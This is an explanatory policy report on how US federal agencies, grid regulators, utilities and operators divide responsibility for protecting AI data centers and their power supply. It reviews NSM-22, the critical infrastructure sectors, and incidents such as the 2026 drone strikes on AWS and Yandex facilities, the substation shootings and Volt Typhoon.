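# Protecting AI data centers and their power supply from cyberattack and sabotage: how US agencies and utilities share the work

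## Who protects AI data centers and the grid today

An AI data center is a facility that mainly trains or runs artificial intelligence models. It has its own power, cooling and network equipment, and the largest ones draw as much electricity as a city. In the United States, private companies own nearly all of these buildings and most of the grid that feeds them, so protecting them from hackers and saboteurs is first the owners' job. A few federal and state agencies can fine a company for a badly secured control room, while others can only offer advice, warnings and help after an attack.

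No single agency is responsible for protecting AI data centers and their power supply. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates federal work on critical infrastructure, but it cannot order a private data center to change its defenses. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) impose binding security rules on the high-voltage grid. The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, relies on commercial power and computing but regulates neither. This arrangement took shape over almost three decades, most of them before anyone built a data center for AI. Analysts want to change it but disagree about how. Some want the government to recognize AI as its own critical infrastructure sector, some would protect essential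 functions within the existing system, some want a larger military role, and others would work through utilities and their regulators.

### From the power plant to the server

A large AI data center that buys power from the regional grid depends on power plants, which may belong to a utility, an independent company that sells power wholesale, or a public body such as the Tennessee Valley Authority. FERC regulates wholesale sales of their power. A state utility commission usually decides whether a utility may charge its customers for building a plant. NERC's security standards apply to plants large enough to matter to the bulk power system (the interconnected high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it running). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also regulates nuclear plants. Gas plants depend on pipelines, and the Transportation Security Administration, another part of DHS, can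 impose security measures on those. The Energy Department advises all of these owners and shares threat information with them, but outside an emergency it has no general power to set their security rules.

Transmission lines are the most heavily regulated part of the path from power plant to data center. Utilities and specialist transmission companies own the lines, and in much of the country an independent grid operator directs the flow of power across them. FERC sets the terms on which interstate lines carry power, and the states generally approve the routes. Most of Texas has its own grid, where the state commission does much of what FERC does elsewhere, but NERC's reliability standards still apply.

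The boundary between utility and customer usually lies at the substation, where transformers step the voltage down. The connection agreement sets the exact point, and some data centers own the substation themselves. On the utility's side, NERC's standards cover equipment that belongs to the bulk power system, and state commissions oversee the lower-voltage local network. Far fewer rules apply on the customer's side. NERC wrote its standards for the companies that run the grid, and they have traditionally not covered customers, however much power those customers draw. But Congress gave FERC reliability jurisdiction over "users" of the bulk power system as well as its owners and operators, so this limit arguably comes more from regulatory habit than from statute.

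The data center operator, which may be a specialist landlord or one of the big cloud companies, owns the switchgear, batteries, generators and chillers inside the fence, along with the computers that control them, known as operational technology. Mark Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 percent of the market. No federal agency sets general cybersecurity rules for this equipment. State environmental regulators issue permits for the generators and local fire officials inspect the batteries, but neither group is looking for sabotage. If a company builds its own power plant on the site, a large generator can come under NERC's standards if it is tied to the grid, but may not if it serves only the building.

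Federal law regulates data center owners in other ways. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) lists reviews of foreign investment and real estate by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the Justice Department's data security program, and export controls on advanced chips. These rules govern who may buy into a site, who may access sensitive data, and where the chips may go. A company could comply with all of them and still leave the software that controls its chillers poorly protected.

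The servers in a data center may belong to the operator or to a tenant. An AI developer can lease a whole building and install its own machines, or rent computing time from a cloud company. A developer that leases the building is typically responsible for securing its models and machines, while the landlord is responsible for physical access, power and cooling. The lease assigns the remaining duties. A government tenant can write security requirements into its contract, which is often the only way a federal agency can set binding rules for what happens inside the building.

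Data leaves a data center over fiber owned by telecommunications carriers or cloud companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the carriers, but that authority does not make it the security regulator of the data centers they connect. The FCC has managed the removal of equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE from US networks. Montgomery praised this as vital national security work, but noted that the Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon got into American carriers through American-made routers.

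Local police also help protect data centers, though federal policy rarely focuses on their role. They are the ones who respond if someone attacks the gate. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a veteran of policing and national security complained that companies discuss jobs, tax revenue and water with local officials but seldom meet with the police chief. As a result, officers could respond to an attack without knowing what the building does.

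### What the law counts as critical infrastructure

Much of the federal system depends on a definition of critical infrastructure that Congress wrote a few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The definition, which is still law, comes from the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, passed as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the definition centers on assets and consequences, so an asset is critical because of what would happen if it stopped working, regardless of its owner or industry.

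Applying that test has proved hard. DHS had 160 key assets in its national database in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco had listed its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City had listed subway stations individually. In 2007 Congress ordered a separate classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for a region or the nation. That list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier. The Congressional Research Service reports that CISA and others told government auditors the results were of little use. Because the list is classified, data center owners have no public register in which to check whether their sites are included.

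Meeting the definition of critical infrastructure does not by itself oblige an owner to do much. The consequences come from other laws that use or adapt the term. Judges can impose longer sentences on hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure. In a declared grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy can issue orders for the parts of the bulk power system that count as "critical electric infrastructure", a narrower term. In 2022 Congress told CISA to require certain companies in the critical infrastructure sectors to report cyber incidents. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 DHS was still arranging meetings to hear objections to it.

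### Sixteen sectors and the agencies that look after them

The federal government divides critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; health care and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater. Each has at least one sector risk management agency, a federal agency that helps the sector's owners and operators assess and reduce their risks.

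Presidents built this system by directive, beginning with President Clinton in 1998. President George W. Bush recast it in 2003 around protecting individual assets from terrorists. In 2013 President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which put more weight on resilience, the ability of a whole system to keep working through any kind of disaster. President Biden replaced PPD-21 on April 30, 2024, with the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, usually called NSM-22. NSM-22 kept the emphasis on resilience and restored some of the earlier attention to particular assets and companies.

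Congress gave the sector agencies a footing in statute along the way. Section 9002 of the 2021 National Defense Authorization Act turned the "sector-specific agencies" of PPD-21 into sector risk management agencies and defined how they and DHS should work together, as CISA's *Section 9002(b) Report* recounts. The act sets out six groups of duties:

- support risk management in the sector, through programs that help owners find and reduce threats and through recommended security measures;
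- assess the sector's risks and rank them;
- coordinate the sector, as its day-to-day federal contact and as chair of the council of government agencies that deal with it;
- help information about threats move between the government and the companies;
- support the response to incidents;
- contribute to emergency preparedness.

The duties listed for sector agencies are all forms of help. Some of these agencies can also issue orders, as the Environmental Protection Agency can to drinking water systems, but that power comes from a different law. For electricity, the two roles belong to separate bodies. The Energy Department is the sector agency for energy, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves reliability standards. FERC is formally part of the department but makes its decisions independently of the Secretary.

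NSM-22 added detail to the statutory duties, requiring each sector agency to name an accountable official of at least assistant secretary rank and to take account of infrastructure the military depends on. In *From the Director*, the Energy Department's cybersecurity office welcomed a new two-year cycle for assessing and managing risk. The memorandum also declared that setting and enforcing minimum security requirements was a primary responsibility of the federal government. That went further than PPD-21, but a president cannot create regulatory power by memorandum, and the White House told agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". Agencies that already had regulatory authority could use it more boldly, but CISA gained no such authority over data centers.

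CISA has two jobs in this system. First, it does the work of the sector agency for much of the economy, including information technology and communications. Montgomery counted ten sectors that DHS leads or helps to lead, nine of them delegated to CISA. (Counts of eight leave out transportation and government facilities, where DHS shares the role with another agency.) Second, CISA is the national coordinator. The 2018 law that created the agency requires its director to "coordinate a national effort" against risks to critical infrastructure. Under NSM-22, this includes studying how failures spread from one sector to another, developing plans for large cyber defense campaigns, and advising on whether the list of sectors needs changing.

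CISA's coordinating role matters more for an AI data center because the data center's most serious dependency, its power supply, belongs to another sector. The Energy Department looks after the grid and CISA looks after the computing, so protecting the data center requires planning for both together. CISA can bring the agencies together to do this but cannot give them orders. Under NSM-22, the agencies sort out overlaps in their work through the Federal Senior Leadership Council, which predates the memorandum and works by consensus. The director of CISA and an official from another sector agency co-chair the council. Disputes it cannot settle go to the National Security Council at the White House.

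Companies have their own sector coordinating councils, through which they agree on positions and meet their government counterparts. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that had let the councils hold those meetings in confidence. Nearly 50 firms from six sectors, including Duke Energy and Southern Company, have also organized without the government, in an alliance described in T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*.

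### Whether data centers have a designation

Some sources say NSM-22 designated data centers as critical infrastructure, and others say data centers have no designation at all. Both describe the memorandum imprecisely.

President Biden kept the sixteen critical infrastructure sectors of PPD-21 and added none, although CISA, in its review under the 2021 act, had seen an opportunity to create sectors for space and the bioeconomy. Neither data centers nor AI has its own sector. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for an AI sector, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

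The government defines sectors by the work they do, so data centers can be covered without having a sector of their own. The information technology sector includes companies that supply computing services, which is the core business of a cloud provider. The communications sector includes the networks that carry data, and many data centers house the equipment where those networks meet. Data centers and cloud infrastructure thus "fall in part under both sectors", in Montgomery's words. He argued that technology has blurred the line between the two, and that the executive branch has not updated its sector definitions in a decade. A campus can also fall under other sectors if it has a power plant that sells to the grid or a tenant doing defense work.

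A data center company can be part of a designated sector even though data centers as a class have no designation. Whether a given facility meets the statutory definition depends on the consequences of losing it. A site that runs services for hospitals and banks easily meets the definition. A site devoted to training a model that nobody yet uses is harder to classify, because its destruction might cost the owner billions of dollars without interrupting any public service. The case for calling it critical would have to rest on national security or the wider economy.

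NSM-22 also required CISA to identify "systemically important entities", organizations whose failure could cause nationally significant, cascading harm, and to use the list to prioritize federal help and risk management requirements. The category applies to companies, not buildings, and a large cloud provider is an obvious candidate. CISA has not published the names.

The blurred boundary could soon have practical effects. Under the incident reporting rule that CISA proposed in 2024, companies would identify the sector that most closely matches their business, and some sectors would face extra criteria. That choice would be harder for a property firm that leases powered, cooled halls but doesn't run the servers than for a cloud company.

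### Whether NSM-22 is still in force

The Trump administration's Executive Order 14239 of March 2025 required the National Security Advisor to review NSM-22 and other policies by mid-September of that year, according to Mondaq's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) describes the aim as moving from an "all-hazards" approach to a "risk-informed" one and giving states and localities more of the work. The deadline passed without a public replacement, and on March 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that the policy documents the order called for were still not available.

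The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) in June 2026. It promises simpler governance across the infrastructure sectors, with fewer advisory bodies and clearer roles, but does not mention NSM-22. CISA released its own strategy on October 26. The agency plans to give lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*, which departs from the spirit of NSM-22. Yet CISA also plans to build frameworks through which sector risk management agencies can act, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* reports, so the sector system was still operating that autumn. In late November the White House announced that it would regroup its cyber staff under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. EdexLive's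 *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* gives no completion date and mentions no new infrastructure directive.

A presidential directive stays in force until a later president revokes or replaces it. No public rescission of NSM-22 is apparent, so it is most likely still formally in force in December 2026, although the administration has said it wants to rewrite it. This is not certain, because presidents can amend national security directives without publishing the change. A new memorandum could not repeal the definition of critical infrastructure, CISA's coordinating duty or the six duties of the sector agencies, which are all in statute. A president could, however, change the list of sectors, reassign a sector from one agency to another, or end the work on systemically important entities.

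### The bodies and their powers

The table sets each body's job beside what it can legally require of somebody else.

| Body | Job | What it can require, and of whom |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | National coordinator; sector agency for information technology and communications; technical help to victims of cyberattacks | Security directives to civilian federal agencies; limited subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable devices; incident reports from covered companies once its rule is final. Cannot order security changes at a private data center |
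| DHS | Leads the national effort; recommends changes to the sectors; manages the federal response to domestic incidents | Security measures for pipelines and ports, through the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard |
| Defense Department | Assesses risk to infrastructure the military depends on; sector agency for the defense industrial base | Contract terms for its suppliers; control of its own bases and networks. No general authority over civilian utilities or data centers |
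| National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department | Foreign signals intelligence; threat warnings and technical guidance | Security requirements for national security systems, chiefly classified and military ones. Only advice for other private systems |
| Energy Department | Sector agency for energy | Emergency orders to grid companies |
| FERC | Regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power | Approves NERC's standards, can direct NERC to write new ones, and can impose penalties. Does not regulate local distribution |
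| NERC | Writes and enforces grid reliability and security standards | Compliance by registered owners and operators of the bulk power system, with fines subject to FERC's review |
| FBI | Investigates cybercrime, terrorism, espionage and sabotage | Evidence and arrests, through the courts. No say over a company's defenses |
| State utility commissions | Oversee retail rates and local distribution, and often the siting of plants and lines | Conditions on utilities' spending and service, including terms for very large customers. Powers vary by state and often exclude city-owned and cooperative utilities |
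| Utilities | Own and run much of the grid | Technical conditions for connecting a customer, within approved terms of service |
| Data center operators | Own or run the building, power and cooling, and often the servers | Contract terms for tenants and suppliers; rules for entering the site |
| Tenants | Control their models and data, and sometimes own the servers | Whatever security terms they can negotiate with the operator |

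After a cyberattack, CISA leads the "asset response", which means helping the victim contain the damage and restore its systems, while the FBI pursues the attackers. The FBI also leads investigations of physical sabotage. An attack that hit a substation and a data center's network on the same day would involve both agencies and the Energy Department, and the order of command among them is less settled than their individual roles.

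The Defense Department has a limited role. NSM-22 gave it the lead in evaluating risks to "defense critical infrastructure", the assets that military operations rely on, many of which belong to private companies. For assets it does not own, the department was to provide advice and support outreach through DHS and the sector agencies. The White House also said that the department "supports defense of critical infrastructure" as part of its national defense mission, but left the day-to-day security of each asset to its owner.

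## Attacks and failures that show what is at risk

No foreign state is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI data center in the United States. A covert attack might never become public, because data center companies have few duties to report one and a tampered chiller can look like a faulty one. The public evidence on this threat is all indirect. States at war have bombed data centers abroad, some of them American-owned. Gunmen have fired on US substations. Chinese hackers have spent years inside the networks of US utilities without switching anything off. These cases show that attacks can badly damage data centers and that hackers can get into US utilities. They do not show whether an enemy could do similar damage to a data center in Virginia, or how much the hackers could break.

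### Strikes on data centers in the Gulf

Early on March 1, 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage and a loss of power to its equipment, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Daily Tribune's *Amazon site exposed in Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that a fire broke out at one UAE site, which had also lost its grid connection, and that firefighters ordered AWS to shut down the backup generators because it was unsafe to run them.

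Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones", separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Many customers had planned for the loss of only one zone. Montgomery told Congress that the attack on one center caused little disruption, but blamed the second strike for leaving millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transportation, food delivery and financial services. An attacker can choose to hit two distant buildings at once, which accidents seldom do.

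AWS warned from the start that physical damage would slow the recovery, as Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported. Drone attacks disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to Arab News' *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). On April 30, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted and expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). It had also stopped billing customers there.

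Six months after the first strikes, AWS was telling customers to leave its Middle East data centers and giving no date for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had permanently lost data because AWS could not recover it from one of the UAE zones or from Bahrain, where the whole region had been offline since April. Customers are responsible for keeping their own backups in another region, so those without them had nothing to restore.

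At first it was unclear whether Iran had meant to hit the data centers. An analyst at the research firm Gartner initially thought the damage was probably a side effect of strikes on other targets nearby. Iran then claimed that it had attacked the sites to identify their role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This claim may have been partly propaganda, but Iran also threatened other US technology companies, which makes an accident less likely. Montgomery said the strikes failed to degrade US military capabilities, but this is hard to check. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS and has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

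AWS also divides its American regions into availability zones, so the failure of two zones together is a real concern there. Iran's method of attack would be harder to repeat in the United States. The Gulf sites were within easy range of Iranian drones, while an enemy would need long-range missiles, or people already inside the country, to attack Virginia. Commercial operators cannot realistically harden a building against missiles in either place. Montgomery himself thinks Russia and China are more likely to use cyberattacks than missiles against the US homeland.

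### Strikes on Yandex's AI computers

Early on October 8, 2026, Ukrainian drones struck a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, that belongs to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. A fire broke out and Yandex suspended operations. Yandex had said in 2021 that the site housed two of its three supercomputers, which it used to train its language model, YandexGPT. This makes the strike a closer precedent for an attack on an AI data center than the Gulf strikes, which hit general cloud facilities. The company reported no injuries but declined to say whether the supercomputers were damaged, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack*.

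The Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of a machine-tool plant that supplies Russia's defense industry. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* noted that either could have been the target. Later attacks made the data center seem the more likely target. Drones disabled several modules of a Yandex data center in Kaluga on October 9 and shut down another in Vladimir two days later, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026). President Zelensky did not explicitly claim the first strike but said that Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its own data centers. Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies in Kyiv since September 23, according to the Bulgarian outlet 24 Chasa's *Украйна започна атаки срещу центрове за данни в Русия*.

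Yandex said the Sasovo strike had not disrupted its main consumer services. However, the cloud zone tied to Sasovo became completely unavailable, and users had trouble reaching the Russian Railways website, news outlets and the property platform Cian, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*. After the Vladimir strike, Yandex called its remaining cloud setup unstable and urged customers to use other recovery plans. It also arranged for rival cloud companies to take in affected customers' data and services, according to 24 Chasa's *Украински удари по центрове за данни на „Яндекс“*.

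The length of the outage at Sasovo is unclear. In the days after the first two attacks, Yandex could not say when it would restore either site, according to UA.News' *Yandex cannot specify a timeline for the restoration of its data centers*. The outlet T-invariant claimed that all three supercomputers had stopped, that cleaning soot from the servers could take half a year, and that replacing their Nvidia chips under sanctions would take years. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) repeated the claim under a headline that went further. Yandex had confirmed damage to the buildings but not to the supercomputers, and a Ukrainian outlet in wartime has an interest in making the damage sound severe.

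The strikes show the danger of concentrating AI training in a few places. A company can often keep its search engine running from another city, but it cannot easily move a training run that needs thousands of chips in one building. Losing a training site might delay a new model by months without causing a public outage. Because it does not face sanctions, a US developer would probably replace its chips faster than Yandex, but it would still have to rebuild the power and cooling.

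Russia's experience also gives some reason to doubt that tougher powers would be enough. In August 2026, President Putin authorized the state to take control of important infrastructure that it judged poorly protected against drones, according to Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*. Two months later, drones fully or partly disabled three of Yandex's five data centers within four days, though the new power may have been too recent to make a difference.

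### Plots and threats inside the United States

The best-documented plot against a US data center dates from 2021, before the boom in AI construction. Seth Aaron Pendley, a Texan, allegedly planned to blow up an AWS data center in Virginia and told an FBI source that he wanted to "kill off about 70% of the internet." After someone reported his posts on a militia forum, an undercover FBI agent supplied him with fake explosives and the FBI arrested him, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Man Arrested After Failed AWS Bomb Plot*. A judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison. AWS lost no service. The case shows that an individual without state backing could choose a data center as a target, but it is weak evidence of whether he could have done serious damage, because the explosives were fake.

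Most of the hostility that reporters described in 2025 and 2026 affected people and construction sites rather than working data centers. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data center, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials in several disputes. Thieves have also raided AI data center construction sites for copper and other valuable equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *Thieves are targeting AI data center construction sites for copper* (2026). These thefts are not evidence of sabotage, but they suggest that building sites are easier to enter than finished data centers.

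In July 2026, members of Extinction Rebellion threw balloons filled with a corrosive mixture over the fence of a data center construction site in Amsterdam, hoping to weaken the foundations. The builder said the foundations were unharmed and the work was on schedule, according to Channel 24's Ukrainian report *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*. The attack could not have interrupted any service because the building was unfinished.

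US police agencies have started to look for more serious attacks. A fusion center in western Pennsylvania, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence, warned in a leaked report that state-sponsored groups, criminals and extremists "may target U.S. data centers." Wired first reported this and similar documents, which Tom's Hardware describes in *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'*. The warning describes no actual plot. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, objected that agencies have a long history of treating protest and strong opinions as precursors to violence.

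Reynolds's objection has some support. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a law enforcement document, obtained by the reporters, showing that police scan social media for posts opposing AI data centers. Most of those posts are lawful speech, and collecting so many could make a real threat harder to find. The FBI learned of Pendley from a member of the public alarmed by his messages. Police may receive fewer such tips if they treat every local opponent as a suspect.

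### The October 2025 Amazon outage

An accidental outage best shows how much Americans depend on one group of data centers. On October 20, 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted the domain name system, which computers use to look up one another's addresses. The machines were intact, but much of the software could not find the services it needed. According to Montgomery, the failure spread to Amazon's store, the payment app Venmo, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Snapchat, AT&T, Delta Air Lines, Zoom and several global banks. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the global economy billions of dollars.

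Amazon's engineers fixed the problem themselves. Montgomery called the cause a simple misconfiguration, while Amazon traced it to a hidden defect in the software that automatically manages address records. Both explanations rule out an attack. Many affected companies had no building in Virginia and may not have known they relied on the region, because their suppliers used it for them. A list of important data centers would therefore be incomplete without a record of which services depend on each one.

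Montgomery also said that close to 70 percent of global internet traffic runs through data centers in Northern Virginia. People in the industry have repeated this figure for years, but it is hard to verify, and no single outage has stopped anywhere near that much traffic. The 2025 failure is better evidence of concentration because its effects were visible.

He argued that sabotage would have caused a longer and worse outage. This is plausible for physical damage, given how long the Gulf repairs took, but less certain for a cyberattack, because engineers can sometimes reverse malicious software changes as quickly as accidental ones. The outage is also weak evidence about AI training, because it interrupted services that people were using, whereas a training site can stop for a day without the public noticing.

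### Gunfire at substations

Attackers have done more damage to the US grid than to US data centers. On the night of April 16, 2013, gunmen attacked the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, which helps supply Silicon Valley. They cut nearby communications cables, fired more than 100 rounds and disabled 17 transformers. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, rerouted power around the site and avoided a major blackout, but repairs took 27 days and the damage exceeded $15 million. The local sheriff's office and the FBI investigated but charged nobody in the decade that followed.

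Jon Wellinghoff, who chaired FERC at the time, considered the attack domestic terrorism and a possible rehearsal for something larger. The FBI found no evidence of terrorism, and a Homeland Security official later suggested that an insider may have been involved. Without a suspect, none of these theories can be confirmed. In 2014 FERC ordered a mandatory standard for the physical security of the most important substations.

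On December 3, 2022, someone shot at two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina. About 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, and some were without it for four days. The county imposed a curfew and opened a shelter while Duke replaced the damaged equipment and the sheriff, the State Bureau of Investigation and the FBI looked for the attackers. Two years later, investigators had not announced any arrests.

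Power companies could reroute electricity around Metcalf because the surrounding network had other paths, but Moore County had fewer. A data center's exposure to this kind of attack depends heavily on its local connections. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes until the generators start, and generators can run for as long as trucks bring fuel. A well-prepared data center might therefore keep running through a four-day outage if fuel kept arriving. Damage to the site's own substation could be worse, because large transformers often take more than a year to replace. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators are now building their own substations, which gives them more control over security but also makes them responsible for it.

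As far as anyone knows, neither shooting was aimed at a data center, and neither attacker has been linked to a foreign state. The shootings show that a few people with rifles can damage the grid and get away. In February 2023, however, the FBI arrested two people who were planning to attack substations around Baltimore in the hope of causing social collapse. Courts later sentenced them to 18 and 20 years. Customers can also disrupt the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a Virginia power line led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once.

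### Chinese access to utility networks

In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, in some cases keeping their access for at least five years. The campaign caused no known blackout. The agencies concluded that the hackers were pre-positioning, or gaining hidden access in peacetime so they could disrupt services in a later crisis.

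One victim was the public power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. The FBI alerted the utility in November 2023, and the security company Dragos later found that the hackers had been in its network for more than 300 days. They had taken information about how the utility operated its equipment and the layout of its grid, but customers never lost power. The utility removed the hackers with help from Dragos and federal agencies. Separately, the FBI used a court order to clean hundreds of private routers that the group had used to disguise its traffic.

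The case for pre-positioning depends on inferring the hackers' motive from their choice of targets. A town utility holds few secrets that would interest an ordinary spy, but its network would be useful to someone who wanted to cut the power. The agencies' explanation therefore fits the targets better than espionage does, though China denies involvement. Access to a utility's office network is not enough to control its breakers, however. The operational technology that controls them often sits on a separate network, and hackers who reach it still need to understand it well enough to cause a particular failure.

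The federal warning covers critical infrastructure in general, and Police1 cautions that it is not evidence that any particular American data center faces a physical attack. It does give data center owners a reason to ask about their utility's security as well as their own. WilmerHale advises them to search their networks for the same kind of hidden access, especially where suppliers can connect remotely.

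### Attacks on industrial controllers

Iranian-linked hackers have already gone beyond hidden access. In April 2026, the FBI and other federal agencies warned that attacks on industrial control systems were causing "operational disruption and financial loss", as Montgomery told Congress later that month. In an earlier, small-scale attack in November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched the affected station to manual operation and customers kept their water, while federal agencies investigated and warned other utilities.

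The 2026 warning is stronger evidence of harm than Volt Typhoon because the attackers it describes disrupted operations. It does not show that they can bring down a large utility or a data center. Controllers vary widely in what they run and how well their owners protect them, and a company that can return to manual control may lose only a few hours. Data centers may have less time to switch their cooling to manual control, since densely packed AI servers heat up quickly.

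In October 2026, attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of supermarkets in France and raised the temperature, forcing the affected stores to throw away stock, according to WilmerHale. Like supermarket refrigerators, data center chillers depend on networked controllers that people outside the information technology department often manage, though the machines differ and the owners of large data centers usually spend far more on security. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at the consultancy FTI, told Bloomberg Government that someone who compromised a data center's cooling, fire-suppression or access systems could "essentially shut down all those computers." No public US case has yet tested his claim on an AI data center.

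### How AI models change what attackers can do

AI models are reducing the time and skill needed for the early stages of such attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimated that a human would need 20 hours. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber later finished all 32 in their best attempts, and that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The test networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so the results do not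 show that a model could shut down a working data center. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but made no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The immediate danger is probably greater for a small utility with a few IT staff than for a large cloud company, but the cloud company may depend on that utility for power.

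## The case for a new critical infrastructure sector

Two months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, a House subcommittee considered whether the US government was organized to defend data centers at home. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said current policy did not make clear which federal agency should understand the risk, work with the industry or lead the response to an attack on a major data center. Supporters of a new critical infrastructure sector base their case on that complaint. CISA now covers data centers only as part of the information technology and communications sectors, which also include software makers, phone companies and satellite operators. An agency responsible for so many industries can neglect one without anybody noticing. Supporters argue that a separate sector for data centers would require one agency to know which of them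 matter most, bring their owners together and lead the federal response after an attack.

The case for a new sector holds even if AI companies are careful. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that AI developers have good commercial reasons to guard their property. But each firm's protection stops at its own perimeter, as ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* puts it, and the worst dangers may lie outside. For example, power lines and fiber often follow the same route, so one accident or attack can cut both. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, adds that many data center clusters get their cooling water from small public utilities with few IT staff, and that no federal body studies the data centers and utilities together. A single company cannot easily find out whether its rivals depend on the same substation or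 pumping station, but a federal agency could ask all of them.

### What Congress heard in April

The April 29 hearing was called to examine whether DHS had the authority, resources and sector structure to defend communications and computing (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks*, 2026). Three of the four witnesses favored some kind of designation for data centers, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a telecommunications trade group, saw a benefit in a separate coordinating council. Montgomery suggested one sector for data centers and cloud providers, because the same companies often own both. Visner (2026), who chairs the Space Information Sharing and Analysis Center, wrote mainly about satellites in his prepared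 testimony but told members that finding a way to treat data centers as critical infrastructure was "absolutely necessary."

Scott Algeier, who runs a similar information-sharing center for the technology industry, took no position on a new sector. He said data centers were already part of critical infrastructure discussions and that his center had set up a group for the companies that run them.

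Support for a new data center sector was limited. Including data centers in an existing sector could satisfy Visner's request. In his written testimony, Montgomery asked Congress to make space the 17th sector, but on data centers he asked only that CISA explain where they and cloud services fit among the current sixteen. He thought the answer would help Congress decide whether data centers and cloud services needed more support. The witnesses came from a think tank, a telecommunications group and two information-sharing centers, and none spoke mainly for data center owners.

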